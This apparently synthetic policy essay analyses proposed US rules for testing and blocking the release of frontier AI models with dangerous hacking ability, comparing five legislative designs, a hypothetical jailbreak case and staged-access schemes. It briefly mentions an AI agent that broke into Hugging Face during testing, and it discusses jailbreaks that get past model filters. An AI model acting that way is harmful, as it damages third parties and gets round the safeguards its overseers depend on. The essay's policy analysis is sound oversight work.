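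## Who should be able to stop a release?

A standards body can set a threshold, but someone still has to block the release of a model that crosses it. No US official has clear legal authority to do that. President Trump's June order creates no licensing power, and the export controls that took Fable 5 offline rest on a doubtful reading of the law. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and members of Congress proposed ways to fill the gap. Two of the five main proposals would require developers to hand over their models for testing but wouldn't let anyone block a release.

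### The parts of a release gate

The design of a review system determines what happens when officials don't act, as two older US systems show. A drug company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so inaction keeps the drug off the market. Companies planning a large merger have to notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, but can then go ahead unless officials ask for more information or go to court.

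A gate for AI models has seven parts:

- Coverage, meaning which models and developers have to go through it.
- The tester, who may make the decision or only advise on it.
- The default, which is what happens to the model if nobody decides anything.
- The burden of proof. Either the developer has to show that the model is safe enough, or the government has to show that it is dangerous. Cyber tests are much better at showing danger than safety, so a developer with a strict burden might never meet it.
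- The deadline for testing, and what happens if the tester misses it.
- The appeal. It matters who can overturn a decision, and also whether the model stays on sale in the meantime.
- Recall, the power to withdraw a model after release.

### Five American designs

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that would let a government agency block or deter dangerous models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), the proposals went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering and were sure to bring accusations that the company wanted to lock in its own dominance.

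Reports differ on which developers the framework covers, but its text clearly requires them to meet two criteria. They must build models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and they must either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A startup with $100 million in revenue and $400 million in research spending would be exempt, even if its model could hack as well as Mythos.

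Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, compares Anthropic's plan to aviation regulation. But an airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers, whereas under Anthropic's plan an outside evaluator reviews a risk report that the developer publishes every six months. A new model could therefore go on sale between reviews with only the developer's own account of its tests.

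The agency could act if the developer had not published the required documents, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if either of them found a significant risk of catastrophe in its assessment. It could then seek fines, bar the developer from releasing more covered models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic presents both these powers and some limits on the agency as options.

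The Anthropic draft bill that Politico published in October would give the government a narrow power to stop a release. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal court to block a model. It would need to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result, and evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk.

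OpenAI's June blueprint, which Khan reproduces with comments, would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend fixes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed the legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

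Khan objects that this requirement would be weakest when CAISI was busiest, and proposes a time-limited extension instead. UK AISI's four-day test of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that a well-funded institute could meet a one-month deadline, but CAISI is not well funded.

Senator Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the NSA a model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding notes that the developer wouldn't have to wait for the NSA to finish testing, and that the bill has no procedure for disputes over the results. The NSA would offer guidance, but the developer could ignore it. A developer that refused to hand over the model would have to pay at least $100,000 a day. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every three minutes. Giving the NSA the weights would also create another copy that foreign spies could try to steal.

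The Great American AI Act began in June as a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Your AI Reference (2026), the draft would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to undergo independent audits every six months. LawAI, a legal research institute, adds that it would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget, and put the centre in charge of the system of private verifiers.

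In July the two representatives and four colleagues introduced a narrower House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). According to BillTrack50's summary, licensed verifiers would assess whether very large developers' safety frameworks are adequate. The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a model by emergency order if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

| | Anthropic's framework | Anthropic's draft bill | OpenAI's blueprint | Warner's Secure AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
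|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models over 10²⁵ operations, from large developers | Frontier models | The most capable models; threshold undecided | Models that do well on tasks posing serious national risks | Frontier models; outside assessments only for very large developers |
| Tester | Developer and outside evaluator | Evaluators who certify themselves | CAISI | NSA | Licensed private verifiers |
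| Default | Release | Release | Release, after the test or the deadline | Release, after 21 days | Release |
| Burden of proof | On the agency, for listed violations | On Commerce, in court | None, as nobody can block | None, as nobody can block | On Commerce, which makes the first decision itself |
| Deadline | Reviews follow six-monthly reports | 72 hours to report an imminent risk | Set by law; a late test doesn't delay release | 21 days, finished or not | Ongoing assessments |
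| Appeal | Fast court review, as an option | A court decides before any block | Nothing to appeal | None described | After Commerce's order |
| Recall | In extreme cases | By court order | No | No | By emergency order |
| Status, December 2026 | Company proposal | Under revision | Company proposal | In the Senate | In the House |

All five let a model go on sale unless somebody acts, so they resemble merger review more than drug approval.

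### One model, three outcomes

Suppose a developer plans to release a model called Heron on 1 March. With its safeguards off, Heron takes over a simulated company network in nine runs out of ten. In February a tester finds a phrase that gets past its filters about half the time. So far the phrase has produced only attacks that weaker models can also carry out. The developer concludes that the phrase is harmless, but the tester suspects it would produce far more advanced attacks on harder targets.

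Under OpenAI's blueprint, the tester works for CAISI, which reports the jailbreak and recommends a stronger filter. The developer publishes the finding, explains why it disagrees, and releases Heron on 1 March. If CAISI hasn't finished by its deadline, the developer can release Heron without a published finding.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the tester works for an evaluator that the developer hired. The evaluator must report a risk to Commerce only if it is imminent, and it may decide that a suspicion isn't enough. If it does tell Commerce, the department has to convince a judge that Heron threatens a billion-dollar attack or more than 50 casualties. The department would probably lose, because its best evidence is a jailbreak that has done nothing special so far.

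The FRONTIER Act also requires an imminent catastrophic risk, but the commerce secretary decides first whether one exists, and a judge reviews that decision only later, if at all. A worried secretary could suspend Heron that afternoon and keep it off the market while both sides tried the phrase on harder code. The order may prevent a disaster if the tester is right, but if the developer is right, hospitals and banks will have gone without a useful tool for a few weeks.

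If everyone agreed that the jailbreak was trivial, Heron would come out on 1 March in all three cases. The designs give different results when the evidence is incomplete, as it often will be a few weeks before a launch.

The standard of proof matters a lot. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that Heron will cause $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $2 billion, while a week's delay would cost a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue about $385 million, even if it lost every sale that week. A court that asked whether the catastrophe was more likely than not would still allow the release. This comparison of costs leaves out what defenders lose by waiting, and the 20% would be little better than a guess.

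### The fight over Anthropic's bill

In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) considers Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The court would not defer to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on sale.

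The complaint about evaluators is especially awkward for Anthropic. The company had warned in its own framework that developers would seek out lenient evaluators, and had suggested licensing, ratings and random assignment as remedies. Hashim does say the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, an understandable concern for a company that lost two products in June. But he accepted that the requirements can't be so strict that nobody uses the power when it's needed, and he compared the procedure to emergency action on workplace safety.

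Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that workplace accidents are an ordinary danger, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. He wants the government to take a model down before arguing the case, but through a formal procedure that the developer could quickly challenge in court.

Cimino defended the $1 billion and 50-casualty thresholds by saying they came from California law, though he thought it was probably time to re-evaluate them. California uses those numbers to decide which risks a developer must plan for, whereas Anthropic's draft uses them to decide when the government may step in, which makes a threshold that is too high more harmful. For instance, the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agent seems to have caused far less than $1 billion in damage.

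It is also unclear how much the bill would protect Anthropic. Cimino said it would not replace export controls, in which case Commerce could presumably shut down another model with a letter. Yet Stanciuc reports that the draft bars any other agency or official from suspending a model, which suggests that suspensions are meant to go only through the courts. On 7 December Dario Amodei said he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its intended task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

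### Should Congress override the states?

Four of the five proposals would override some state laws on frontier AI, though Anthropic's framework would do so only in exchange for a federal law at least as strong as the framework's strictest measures. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would even have overridden a California law that makes developers summarise their training data, which has little to do with catastrophes. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought that as written it would do more harm than good because of the override.

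The best argument for overriding state laws is that a developer can't sensibly sell a different model in each state. The political argument, which Cimino notes, is that some members of Congress are reluctant to pass any AI law that doesn't restrain regulation somewhere. But California, New York and Illinois have passed such similar laws that complying with all three can't be much harder than complying with the strictest. States can also tighten their rules while Congress is stuck, and Hashim thinks stronger state laws are imminent.

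Khan raises a more practical problem with OpenAI's version. Congress can cancel state laws in a day, but CAISI might need years to develop its tests. Developers would face neither set of rules in the meantime. Congress could avoid this fairly easily by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

Anthropic has promised to rewrite its wording on this. Cimino wants to make clearer that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

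### Stopping development instead

Some people want to stop development as well as release. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. A definition broad enough to catch a dangerous system early may also cover products that people already use.

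The ban is also a clumsy way to deal with cyber risk, because a model can be very good at hacking without being superintelligent. Casar has since said that a priority for the next Congress is a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI.

Others have gone to court under existing law. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to a Claims Journal report that month. The plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models, and cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that the technology could threaten humanity.

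The non-profits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices. Judges can issue injunctions under these laws, but private plaintiffs generally have to show that they have lost money or property, which is hard to do before a catastrophe happens. Judges are also wary of using such laws to make economic policy. A new federal law could end the case before a judge decides it. Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft would stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

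### Which institution should decide?

OpenAI's blueprint states that governments, not companies acting alone, must determine the rules and safeguards, yet leaves every release decision to the developer. That approach has some merit, because developers know their models best and can act within hours, and Anthropic held back Mythos Preview without being ordered to. But another developer might have released it, and a developer that misjudges a jailbreak suffers only part of the resulting harm.

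The NSA's knowledge of attackers would be valuable, but the agency is secretive and may want to use the models itself, so it is better suited to advising on the decision than making it.

A court has no product to sell and usually has to explain its decisions publicly. But a judge can't run a model against a simulated network, and would have to choose between experts who disagree about tests that are only months old.

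A civilian regulator could do its own testing and publish its criteria. Khan points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government could assess them directly instead of building a private industry to do it. The main worry is political pressure on the regulator, given the secrecy of the Fable 5 suspension and the White House's growing control over CAISI.

A civilian regulator should probably be able to suspend a model immediately, but only for a short fixed period. The regulator would have to show the developer its evidence, and the suspension would lapse unless a court upheld it. Anthropic's framework lists something close to this as an option for imminent risks. In Heron's case, two weeks would probably be long enough to try the phrase on harder code.

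The president could punish a disfavored company by delaying a release for even two weeks, especially just before a launch. Anthropic proposes that the agency hold equally capable models to the same standards, and that any developer that thinks it was held to a different standard be able to challenge the agency quickly in court. That wouldn't prevent every abuse, but a judge could check whether the agency had treated similar models alike.

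### Prospects after the midterms

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January will die, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

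Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune have been working on another bill, which Semafor called the only viable option before 2027. Cruz described it as addressing biological or nuclear threats, so it may not cover hacking. Newsquawk (2026) relays a report that disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold.

Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight but won't end the patchwork of state laws. The FRONTIER Act looks most likely to pass, since it has three sponsors from each party. Warner's bill should get a hearing more easily in a Senate his party controls. Anthropic's draft still needs its rewrite and a sponsor, and OpenAI's blueprint has to be turned into a bill. The Sanders ban is the least likely to pass.

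President Trump would have to sign any of these bills, unless two-thirds of both houses overrode his veto. He prefers self-regulation, but he may accept an emergency power for his own commerce secretary more readily than a testing requirement for every frontier developer.

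## Does mandatory testing do more good than harm?

Mandatory testing here means that a developer can't release a model until someone else has tested it or a deadline has passed. Some well-informed people think a law requiring this would do harm. But a short test of the most capable models probably does more good than harm, as long as defenders can use the model while everyone else waits. An approval process with no deadline is much harder to justify.

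### Arguments for a mandate

Most of the harm from a bad release would fall on outsiders, such as hospitals that never bought the model. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, argues that markets handle the largest AI externalities poorly. Even the developers' own organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, accepts that agents able to find and exploit flaws could threaten public safety. It adds that attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have already used advanced agents to scout networks, break in and steal data.

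Holding developers liable for attacks that use their models might address the risk without delaying releases. Castro (2026) points out in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* that US law punishes fraud and defamation after publication and doesn't make writers get approval first. But victims may never learn which model an attacker used, and a small developer couldn't pay for a billion dollars in damage.

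Testing and liability may work better together. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) presents an economic model in which neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing is enough to produce the best outcome for society. Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don'ts of Regulating AI* summarises the paper's remedy as mandatory testing plus limited liability. The finding is theoretical, but the logic is sound, because a developer that expects to pay for damage has a reason to look for problems the official test misses.

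Some releases also can't be undone. Carvao (2026) argues in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that the public gains nothing when dangerous cyber capabilities are discovered only after launch. A developer can limit future harm by withdrawing a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within hours, but attackers keep any exploits they have already written with it. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so Carvao's argument is strongest for those models.

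Carvao also reports that CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities that the companies later patched. This is good evidence that government testing is useful, but weaker evidence for a law requiring it, because CAISI did the work under voluntary agreements.

Mandatory testing also gives defenders time to prepare. Ball and Frazier observe that developers increasingly know what their models can do weeks or months before the organisations that must defend against them. They would close this gap with voluntary tests. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a think-tank report, goes further and recommends that the government require a review of about 30 days for models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Officials would have to meet a high bar to delay a release longer.

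But a 30-day wait doesn't fix any flaws by itself. If only a government laboratory has the model, a bank can't use it to find its own weak points. Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. A month could be long enough to patch flaws that defenders find in the first two weeks, but only if they have the model, and users would still have to install the patches.

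A common rule would also stop careful developers from losing business to careless ones. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards. A mandate would make those companies wait for testing too, if the government could regulate them.

Caution can be profitable, though. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) notes that selective access lets both companies keep frightening abilities away from the public while still making money from them. The third or fourth company to build a model with these abilities may find fewer customers for a restricted version, and would then be more tempted to sell the model to everyone.

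### Arguments against

Delaying a model's release hurts defenders as well as attackers. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool called Claude Security, its customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. If a testing rule had delayed that model by a month, many of those flaws would have stayed open longer. The best response is to give defenders early access, but no early-access scheme will reach everyone who would have used the public model.

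How much this matters depends on how long the delay is. Carvao quotes Castro's warning that innovation would "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, was less worried about reviews that take "a few days or a few weeks", but feared a bloated bureaucracy. Janet Vestal Kelly of the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future, by contrast, welcomed vetting models as a way to protect children, jobs and the country.

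When a model passes a test, the public may also become more confident in its safety than the evidence supports, especially if the test was hurried. Cyber tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe, and Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that evaluators are struggling with fast development and rising computing costs.

Supporters of testing mostly concede this. CSIS doesn't expect a review to find every problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) calls release gates "necessary but insufficient" and points out that people got unauthorised access to Mythos while it was still restricted. The group wants developers to report incidents whether or not a model is on sale. That would help, as would a rule that passing the test is no defence in a lawsuit. There is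 little evidence on whether a pass would make banks or hospitals less careful.

Testing a model also can't show the context in which people will use it. An exploit that is harmless against a patched machine would be disastrous against an old one that runs a water plant. Castro argues that the deeper problem is insecure code and outdated infrastructure, which criminals already exploit without advanced AI. He would give CAISI more money and improve the systems under attack.

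He is right about the old machines, but a government can repair them and test models too. Crash tests are useful even though the testers don't know who will drive the car. The objection is stronger if the budget is fixed, since money spent on testing can't also be spent on replacing a hospital's old server.

Compliance costs could favour large firms. If an outside audit costs $300,000, the low end of the estimates for a basic one, it would take 3% of revenue for a startup with $10 million in revenue, but only 0.0015% for a developer with $20 billion. Most of the American proposals deal with this by exempting small companies. It would be better for the government to pay for the tests and decide who needs one by the model's capability, not the developer's revenue.

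Finally, officials may abuse the power. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears they would hold models "hostage for political concessions". Castro asks how Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have gone if the government could easily have delayed all the company's commercial releases.

Favouritism is a serious worry, and the suspension of Fable 5 makes it more so. But Commerce suspended the model without any testing law. A statute with published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal could leave officials less room for favouritism than they have now. Carvao wants Congress to set such limits, and Americans for Responsible Innovation wants unbiased technical experts involved. A vague statute would make things worse, because officials could delay a disfavoured company's model by asking for more tests.

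### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a test has a probability *q* of finding a serious flaw in a model's safeguards that the developer then fixes. Without the fix, attackers would use the model to do harm worth *H*. They could have caused a share *s* of that harm with other models anyway, so the fix prevents only (1 − *s*)*H*. The test delays the release by *T* days, each day of delay costs users a benefit *B*, and the test itself costs *C*. Testing pays if

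*q*(1 − *s*)*H* > *TB* + *C*

All the numbers here are invented. Let *q* be 0.1, *H* $5 billion, *T* 30 days, *B* $5 million and *C* $10 million. The right side is then 30 × $5 million + $10 million, or $160 million. The left side depends on *s*:

| Case | Expected harm prevented | Cost | Does testing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.5, 30 days | $250 million | $160 million | Yes |
| *s* = 0.8, 30 days | $100 million | $160 million | No |
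| *s* = 0.8, 4 days | $100 million | $30 million | Yes |
| *s* = 0.8, 30 days, but early access saves 60% of the lost benefit | $100 million | $70 million | Yes |

With a 30-day delay, testing does more harm than good once attackers could do more than 68% of the harm with other models. So two people who agree about everything else could disagree about testing because one thinks rival models are nearly as good. A quick test is much easier to justify. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, and at that speed testing in this example would do more good than harm until attackers could do 94% of the harm with other models.

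The formula leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- Developers may fix flaws before the test because they know it is coming. This benefit doesn't show up in *q*, which counts only what the test finds.
- The test can do damage itself, as when OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face.
- A pass may make people careless, which would reduce the left side.
- *H* is an average. A certain loss of $5 billion and a 1% chance of losing $500 billion both give the same *H*, but many people would pay more to avoid the second.
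- The harm falls mostly on outsiders, while the developer and its customers bear most of the delay. Adding the two together hides who gains and who loses.
- The delay may overlap with work the developer would do anyway. If the company needs two weeks to prepare its launch, a two-week test may cost no time at all.

Nobody knows *q* or *H* well enough to calculate whether mandatory testing does more good than harm. The example is more useful for showing what to argue about and how much a government can gain by testing quickly.

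### Drugs and aircraft

Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, said in May that the administration was considering an order requiring advanced AI to be "proven safe" before release, as drugs are. Castro thinks the comparison is misplaced because models are information products, more like software or speech. This argument is stronger for a chatbot's opinions than for an agent that breaks into a network.

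Castro cites a more worrying figure from aviation, where the safety review of a new aircraft takes five to nine years. Much of that time overlaps with designing and flying the aircraft, so not all of it is delay, and a 30-day limit on AI reviews would prevent reviews that long. But a law that requires developers to prove safety and sets no deadline could lead to long delays.

The 737 MAX disasters showed that long reviews don't guarantee safety either. But Boeing's self-certification makes the disasters a better argument for independent testing than against testing.

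In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain that drug approval makes companies test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator usually demands stronger evidence than a company would want for itself. Companies also behave well because they will need approval for their next product. Most of the cost comes from the experiments rather than the agency's decision, which suggests that a faster agency wouldn't make drug-style approval cheap.

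Carpenter and Ezell also list the conditions this approach needs to work. A drug regulator knows which molecule it is judging and most of the ways a drug can go wrong, such as liver damage, and it has standard methods for measuring them. Companies can't easily hide their trials. Carpenter and Ezell argue that frontier AI fits these conditions badly because the product is hard to define, the possible harms are deeply uncertain, and many different actors build on and use each model.

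Drug-style approval seems to suit hacking better than most other AI risks, because testers can count how often a model takes over a network. No one can measure a vague danger such as social disruption that way. But a developer can update a model the week after it is approved, while an approved drug stays the same molecule. Carpenter and Ezell don't judge whether approval does more good than harm even for drugs, so their work can't show that it would for AI.

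### Staged access as a middle course

In a new version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether an AI model should be released immediately or go through a limited trial. After a trial, the regulator would use what it learned to decide whether to release the model fully or withdraw it. In the paper's theoretical model, this approach achieves the best outcome for society. A tax on expected harm does not, partly because the regulator can't see what developers believe about the risks.

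Staged access is a rough version of this, with the developer usually acting in place of the regulator. The best-known case is Project Glasswing. In April 2026 Anthropic named its launch partners, which were mostly very large companies, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia, along with the non-profit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access to Mythos Preview. In June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including some that work in power, water and healthcare.

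After about a month, Anthropic said the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Mozilla's result is the most impressive because it includes the repairs.

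Repairs have been much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. The May figures come from Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026). Both sets include flaws found by other Claude models.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
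| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. Some of the reports are probably false alarms, because 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, and Anthropic may not know about some patches. The backlog is still large. Anthropic had almost 38,000 candidate flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them. As early as May, some maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

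Outsiders have doubted these records. Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that the dashboard counted 421 patched flaws, while the detailed ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, but maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can check his arithmetic. The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher, complaining in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost nothing had been patched and that the company expected people to trust it without details.

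Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them, but it has less excuse for giving totals that don't match.

The head start helped some projects more than others. In the nine weeks between the launch of Glasswing and the public release of Fable 5, Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws, but most volunteer projects had barely started. A law that only required a longer wait would help them less than paying people to check reports and write patches. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software. The credits pay for more use of Claude, which can write patches, but volunteers still need time to review the patches.

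### OpenAI's larger circle

OpenAI has given access to many more people than Anthropic has, at different levels. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's small, closed group with OpenAI's trusted-access scheme, which the company said it was expanding to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. The paper argues that a larger scheme gives different organisations more opportunities to reproduce each other's findings, but doesn't automatically solve the problem of checking and repairing flaws.

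The scheme is now part of a product line called Daybreak. According to OpenAI, individuals and organisations can apply for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, which makes some models refuse fewer security requests. The higher tier, Daybreak Red, is open only to approved businesses, with a few exceptions. GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless an organisation has Red, and the specialised GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval.

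OpenAI decides who gets access by considering an applicant's identity, intended use and risk, and whether the applicant could strengthen security more widely. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee access. OpenAI's guide to the scheme has no figures for how many flaws its users have found or fixed, so it is hard to say whether this larger group of users has led to more fixes than Glasswing.

Widening access also gives attackers more chances to get in through a stolen identity or a dishonest employee. Sharing a model's results without sharing the model can reduce that risk. Since August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code. They get a list of flaws and suggested patches, but can't ask the model to write an exploit. This looks like the best option for a hospital with a small security staff, if it can afford the plan and has someone to install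 the patches.

### Who chose, and who missed out?

Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners, with some involvement from the US government. It looked for organisations where an attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of those it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to use a scarce resource, but a rural hospital will almost never qualify. The hospital still benefits when its software suppliers qualify.

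Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic followed its own criteria. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the new members. According to Axios, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

The European Commission still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos on 28 April, according to ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026). Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026) relays reports that five large US banks had the model, while senior European sources knew of no European bank that did. Deutsche Bank's chief executive, Christian Sewing, said that everyone was trying to get access but that it was right to limit it for now, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

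The exclusion was never complete, since the Eclipse Foundation, an open-source organisation based in Europe, took part from the start, according to FS-ISAC's *EWS* (2026). The June expansion reportedly reached France, Germany, Italy and several other European countries (Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*). Competition also gives excluded organisations other options. If The Executive Brief's *UK banks pivot to OpenAI after Anthropic snubs them from Mythos access* is right, HSBC and Lloyds turned to OpenAI after Anthropic left out most British banks.

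In October Anthropic moved towards OpenAI's approach by opening a three-tier verification programme that security teams can apply to join. That is fairer than lobbying, but the company still decides who gets in. A testing law could require developers to publish their criteria, give reasons when they reject an applicant, and reserve places for small hospitals and utilities or the firms that protect them. It could also set a minimum period of early access, which Trump's June order doesn't.

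An American law would do less for defenders abroad. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that another state's export decision can cut a country's defenders off from the best models while its attackers keep theirs. Foreign users of Mythos 5 lost access to the model in June after one letter from the Commerce Department.

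## What if the model is open or foreign?

A national release gate binds only developers that want to do business in that country. If Congress required every frontier model to pass a test before release, OpenAI would have to comply, but Moonshot AI could still publish a model's weights in China, and anyone in the United States could download them. The gate would delay attackers' access to a given capability rather than prevent it, and the delay is more useful the further open models lag behind the models the gate covers.

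A foreign model that stays on its developer's servers is a slightly easier case, because the developer can still ban users or withdraw the model. A government can also stop local companies from selling access to it, but that wouldn't stop a criminal abroad from using the model to attack a local hospital.

### How far behind are open models?

In July 2026, UK AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber capability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the method. The institute gave each model 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also ran each model ten times against simulated networks, including one called The Last Ones. For each open model, it then found the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between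 their release dates.

| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The headline figure comes from GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that was the strongest open model at the time. The institute had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The institute puts less weight on the simulated networks because it has only a few. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it didn't tune its setup to get the most out of them.

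Kimi K3, which came out in July, roughly fits the estimate. NIST reports that it averaged 17 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones and finished the attack once in ten tries. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, had averaged 16 steps. Kimi K3 was much further behind at writing exploits. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target in 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the leading closed models did so in 20 on average.

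UK AISI warns that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict when open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were unusually large jumps. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open equivalent would arrive between August and November 2026. Kimi K3's weak exploits suggest it could take longer.

Models are improving so fast that a lag of even a few months makes a real difference in ability. If the length of tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as UK AISI estimated in February, a model 4 to 7 months behind can handle tasks roughly a third to a half as long. But open models are cheaper to run. A full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker with thousands of possible targets might prefer the weaker model.

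### What can a few months achieve?

Even if a gate blocked a closed model forever, attackers would have similar abilities within about 4 to 7 months, provided open developers kept up by themselves. The delay could be longer if those developers rely on copying the closed model's answers. In the earlier cost-benefit formula, the share of harm that attackers could do with other models starts low and climbs towards 100% as open models catch up.

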